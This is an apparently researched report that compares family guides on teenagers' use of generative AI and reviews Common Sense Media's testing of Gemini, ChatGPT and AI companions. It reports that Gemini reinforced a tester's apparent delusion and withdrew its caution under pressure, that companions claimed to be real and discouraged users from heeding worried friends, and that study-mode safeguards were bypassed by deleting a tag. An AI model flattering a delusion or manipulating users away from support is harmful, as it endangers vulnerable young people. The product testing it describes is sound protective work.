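| Use of AI | Does ConnectSafely's advice allow it? | Possible class rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting culprits | Yes, with the teacher's permission | Yes, after the student has written down two of her own |
| Making an outline | Unclear | No |
| Commenting on a finished draft | Unclear | Yes, but no rewritten sentences |
| Correcting spelling | Unclear | Yes |
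| Writing paragraphs | No | No |

ConnectSafely asks for honesty but doesn't say what form it should take. The class rule could require students to add a note at the end of the essay saying which tool they used, what they asked it and what they kept. For anything not on the list, the teacher could borrow the "no until yes" principle that one school in the MIT guide adopted.

Students can help decide which uses of AI count as cheating. A film production teacher had teams debate a list of uses, ordered from the most AI to the least. Nearly everyone agreed that the first two were cheating, but they argued over uses that involved less AI, such as getting AI feedback on a student's own draft. Teachers can also adapt a sample student agreement from TeachAI, which NEA's *AI Education Partner Resources* recommends.

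Putting the rule in writing helps. A middle school student told the MIT interviewers about a teacher who had tried to explain how to use AI legitimately in research. The class heard only that they could use AI in their papers, and many copied its text directly into them. The same student thought the pace of the work pushed classmates to cheat, and better wording won't fix that. Nobody has tested a rule like the one above, and Justin Reich, who directs the MIT lab, advises teachers to tell students that a new approach is just for this unit or this semester.

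## How does the advice compare with that of Common Sense Media and similar groups?

Other groups' general guides give families much the same advice as ConnectSafely's. The groups differ more over AI companions (chatbots designed or used as friends, partners or confidants) and over whether to test the products children use.

Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to Generative AI* (2024) is the oldest of the three American guides compared here. *Let's Talk About Generative AI* (2025), from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), is partly a worksheet for parents and teenagers to fill in together.

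| | ConnectSafely (February 2026) | Common Sense Media (September 2024) | FOSI (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Confirm important facts with a trusted source | Double-check; practise on a topic the child knows well | Double-check before believing or sharing |
| Privacy | Keep out Social Security numbers and financial details | Keep out names, addresses and photos; use privacy controls | Keep out names, addresses and photos |
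| Cheating | Ask the teacher; be honest about using AI | Discuss responsible use; check the school's policy | Follow school rules; don't use AI as a shortcut |
| Deepfakes | Warns of bullying and impersonation | Warns of bullying | Not covered |
| Age limits | Know the limits (gives no ages) | Usually 13, but rarely checked | Not covered |

ConnectSafely, Common Sense Media and FOSI all tell families to check what a chatbot produces, avoid giving it personal details and follow the school's rules. None of them explains what to do when a child is the victim of a deepfake.

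ConnectSafely's examples of private information are things few teenagers would type into a chatbot anyway, while the other two groups mention photos, which teenagers do share. Common Sense Media has the best exercise on accuracy. A child asks the chatbot about something they know very well, such as a favourite sport, and looks for mistakes, so they don't need to find an academic journal to check the answers. But parts of its guide are out of date. It says that AI tools generally lack parental controls, though ChatGPT added them a year later.

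FOSI's worksheet ends with a checklist for parent and teenager to sign, including blanks for one family rule and a date to review it. This is a sensible response to FOSI's research, in which 57% of teenagers said their parents had no household rules about generative AI.

On Safer Internet Day 2026, Webwise, part of the Irish Safer Internet Centre, published a similar guide that includes the views of young people and parents, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). The Welsh government's guide for parents and carers emphasises supervision more than ConnectSafely does, and suggests that parents might limit AI to particular tasks such as homework.

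### How Common Sense Media tests products

ConnectSafely advises parents who are unsure about an AI service to look up reviews and ratings, but it doesn't publish any. Common Sense Media does, through its Youth AI Safety Institute. (FOSI has done some testing too. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes its conclusion from November 2025 that ChatGPT's account protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content".)

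According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers ask the company for information, list the product's features and write a test plan. They then use the product while posing as different kinds of teenagers, where possible on accounts registered to minors with the protections switched on. They often repeat prompts because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The company sees the findings before publication and can correct facts but has no say over the rating.

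The researchers rate the product's risk as Minimal, Low, Moderate, High or Unacceptable on eight principles, such as safety, fairness and use of data. They also test for "Red Lines", severe harms such as facilitating suicide or disordered eating. A product must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

Researchers base the overall rating on how serious each harm would be and how likely it is, not on an average. A severe harm counts as High risk even if it is unlikely, and as Unacceptable if it is any more likely. A harm with limited consequences counts as Moderate at most, even if researchers expect it every time. This is a reasonable way to rate a product used by millions of children, but parents can't tell from an "Unacceptable" rating how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

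### The ratings of Gemini and ChatGPT

In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and teen versions of Gemini "High Risk". According to its announcement, *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025), both looked like the adult product with extra safety features and could produce unsuitable material about sex, drugs and alcohol. They did make clear to children that they were talking to a computer and not a friend. The announcement includes no reply from Google.

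The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Gemini with Teen Protections* has more detail on the teen version. Gemini refused sexual role play, and it handled short, explicit statements of distress well. In longer conversations it often missed connected symptoms. When one tester posed as a teenager with psychosis, Gemini helped "harden" the teenager's room against electromagnetic spying. It later suggested that the belief might be a delusion, but withdrew the suggestion when the tester insisted nothing was wrong.

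The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated October 7, 2026, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Testers ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version in August. They found that parental alerts were missing, that self-declared 13-year-olds were not moved from adult accounts to the teen version, and that there were problems with crisis support and homework.

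Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that responses to 201 of the mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. This could be a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT provided one for 77% of these prompts before the launch and 74% after. Mentions of a hotline fell more sharply, from 33% to 23%, and from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression.

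Many of these failures were partial. After the launch, ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94% of the same cases, so it must have done so in at least 20 of every 26 replies that offered no crisis resource. The Youth AI Safety Institute also found that ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm, and the institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the crisis advice sound. The institute cautions that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the decline.

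The homework results are clearer. ChatGPT's Study mode is supposed to guide students with hints and questions, and a parent with a linked account can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in that mode. Testers left the mode by deleting the "@study" tag from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Study mode also often displayed a "Show me the answer" button. When Study mode was off, ChatGPT usually suggested turning it on, but it did the homework in all 80 runs.

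OpenAI disputes the assessment. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said it consulted education experts and teenagers before deciding to let teenagers leave Study Hours. That may be a good design, but a parent who sets the hours could easily assume that teenagers can't leave. OpenAI also said its own, larger dataset showed more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 during the testing period. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT offered hotlines more reliably or had more conversations that called for one.

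OpenAI has a stronger case on age prediction. It said the process can take up to two weeks, twice as long as the institute's test lasted, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than the teen version provides. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, still said that "we're recommending that teens don't use it".

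### Gemini in school accounts

In August 2026 the institute objected when Google turned Gemini on by default in Google Classroom for many school pupils. Previously it had been on by default only for students aged 18 and over. Robbie Torney, who runs the institute's AI assessments, complained in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Google had left school administrators to notice the change. Several administrators told the New York Times that they had learned of it only afterwards.

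The change affected only schools whose students could already use the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. But a school that had approved an app for some purposes had not necessarily agreed to a Gemini tab beside every assignment. Google told the Times that the change would let students ask about the materials their teachers had provided, which might be useful but doesn't explain why Google didn't ask schools first.

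The institute had also rated the school version of Gemini "High Risk" in January 2026. It found that students could easily leave Guided Learning mode and have Gemini write a full essay. Administrators who allow Gemini can't stop students from using it to discuss personal or emotional problems. This limitation matters more if the institute is right that Gemini handles those problems badly.

### AI companions

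Common Sense Media says nobody under 18 should use AI companions. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Social AI Companions*, it reports that the chatbots often claimed to be real, to have feelings, or to eat and sleep. When testers mentioned that friends were worried about how much they used a companion, the companion discouraged them from listening. Common Sense Media also advises teenagers not to use general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini for companionship or emotional support.

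Common Sense Media's survey figures are less alarming than its rule against AI companions for under-18s might suggest. It found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Among those users, 33% had discussed something serious with one instead of a person, but 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. A ban for everyone under 18 would therefore restrict many teenagers who seem to be coping, as well as those who need protection.

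Magid objects to this kind of rule. In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenager's private chats with its AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics discussed. *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* (Magid, 2025) describes these tools and the lawsuits over teenage suicides linked to other companies' chatbots. It also cites research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on nearly 1,000 people that linked heavier daily use to more loneliness and emotional dependence. Magid concludes that people should not "confuse severity with prevalence", and that parents should base decisions on their own child's experience rather than on news of serious but rare cases.

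Magid is right that a few terrible cases don't show that most teenagers are in danger. Common Sense Media's ratings don't depend on that claim, because they deliberately give great weight to rare but severe harms. The weakness in Magid's advice is that it relies on parents knowing what their child is experiencing. FOSI found that 42% of teenagers had talked about their feelings with a chatbot, and some do so because they are uncomfortable talking to other people. A parent may not notice a problem until late, which is a reason for a stricter rule for a child who is already isolated or unwell.

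Magid deserves credit for disclosing at the end of the article that ConnectSafely advises Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI and has received financial support from all three. OpenAI also collaborated on the family guides published two months later. Character.AI makes companion chatbots, so ConnectSafely has taken money from companies whose products Common Sense Media thinks no teenager should use.

The Parent and Teen Guide leaves out nearly all of this. It says that a chatbot can feel like a person but is "just a machine", and it treats telling a chatbot about a mental health condition as a privacy issue. The guide doesn't mention AI companions, signs that a teenager is becoming dependent on a chatbot, or where to get help in a crisis. Magid had written about these emotional risks more than three months before the date on the guide. The conversation tips that OpenAI published with ConnectSafely's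 input are better here, since they suggest asking teenagers how they feel after using ChatGPT and when a friend, relative or counsellor would be more useful.

### Common Sense Media's own ties to OpenAI

Common Sense Media also takes money from companies whose products it evaluates. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to produce AI guidelines and educational materials, Kelly reports in *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*. The institute states that its funders include makers of products it evaluates, and ABC News names OpenAI as a funder of Common Sense Media.

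The institute says it keeps full editorial control, and its verdict on ChatGPT is good evidence for that, because a group trying to please OpenAI would be unlikely to tell teenagers to stop using the company's main product. But a harsh review doesn't rule out influence elsewhere, and the two organisations have also worked together on legislation. ConnectSafely has published no comparably harsh review of a funder's AI product.

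OpenAI and Common Sense Media began as opponents. OpenAI's lobbyists fought a child-safety bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Each then proposed a California ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from some AI systems.

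On January 9, 2026, they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which OpenAI later promoted on ConnectSafely's Safer Internet Day website. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would have required companies to estimate users' ages, provide parental controls and submit to independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and AI that fosters emotional dependence in them.

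In March, other child-safety and civil society groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, argued that the protections were too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. Another critic told LAist that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers.

OpenAI's handling of the campaign made matters worse. It pledged $10 million to advance the act and reportedly provided all the funding for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The coalition didn't mention OpenAI's funding when it asked child-safety groups for support. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that the discovery gave one nonprofit leader "a very grimy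 feeling". At least two groups left, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Common Sense Media had publicly announced its own alliance with OpenAI, but the episode shows that even professional advocates can struggle to tell who is paying for a child-safety campaign.

The same article says that the ballot measure was put on hold after Common Sense Media met opponents in February, and that its backers turned to the legislature. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed a different measure, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

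Adam's Law therefore enacts many of the ballot measure's aims. It also requires age verification, parental controls and limits on advertising aimed at children, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). Companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harms such as romantic role play or emotional manipulation. OpenAI helped negotiate the law and supported it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks, each with its own demands.

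### A 14-year-old who wants Gemini for homework

If a 14-year-old asked to use Gemini for history homework, a parent following ConnectSafely's guide would check the minimum age, which is usually 13, and ask whether the teacher allows AI. The parent would probably say yes and might try Gemini with the teenager, who would have to verify the facts and be honest about using it.

Common Sense Media would also allow Gemini in most cases, despite the "High Risk" rating. In September 2025 it advised that teenagers aged 13 to 17 could use chatbots on their own for schoolwork and creative projects, but not for emotional support. It suggests that parents consider avoiding Gemini altogether if a teenager struggles with mental health, has few friends or tends to depend too much on technology. ConnectSafely's guide does not single out these teenagers, although Magid's advice to decide according to the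 child could lead a well-informed parent to the same conclusion.

FOSI would have the family write down a rule, sign it and set a date to review it. The rule could be that Gemini is for homework the teacher has approved and that personal problems go to a named adult. The parent should also ask whether the school has already switched Gemini on. Refusing the app wouldn't keep AI out of homework. Torney reports that the AI features in ordinary Google Search completed all 180 assignments in the institute's tests, and that families can't turn off the version of Gemini built into those features.

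### Do the guides change what families do?

None of these groups cites a study showing that families behave differently after reading its guide. Common Sense Media writes that research shows children feel more confident about using AI safely when their families discuss it, but it doesn't name the research, and feeling more confident doesn't necessarily make children more careful.

Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that most families get little help from parental controls on social media because they don't understand them or never turn them on. A guide could explain the controls, but only to parents who find and read it, and those parents may already have been paying attention.
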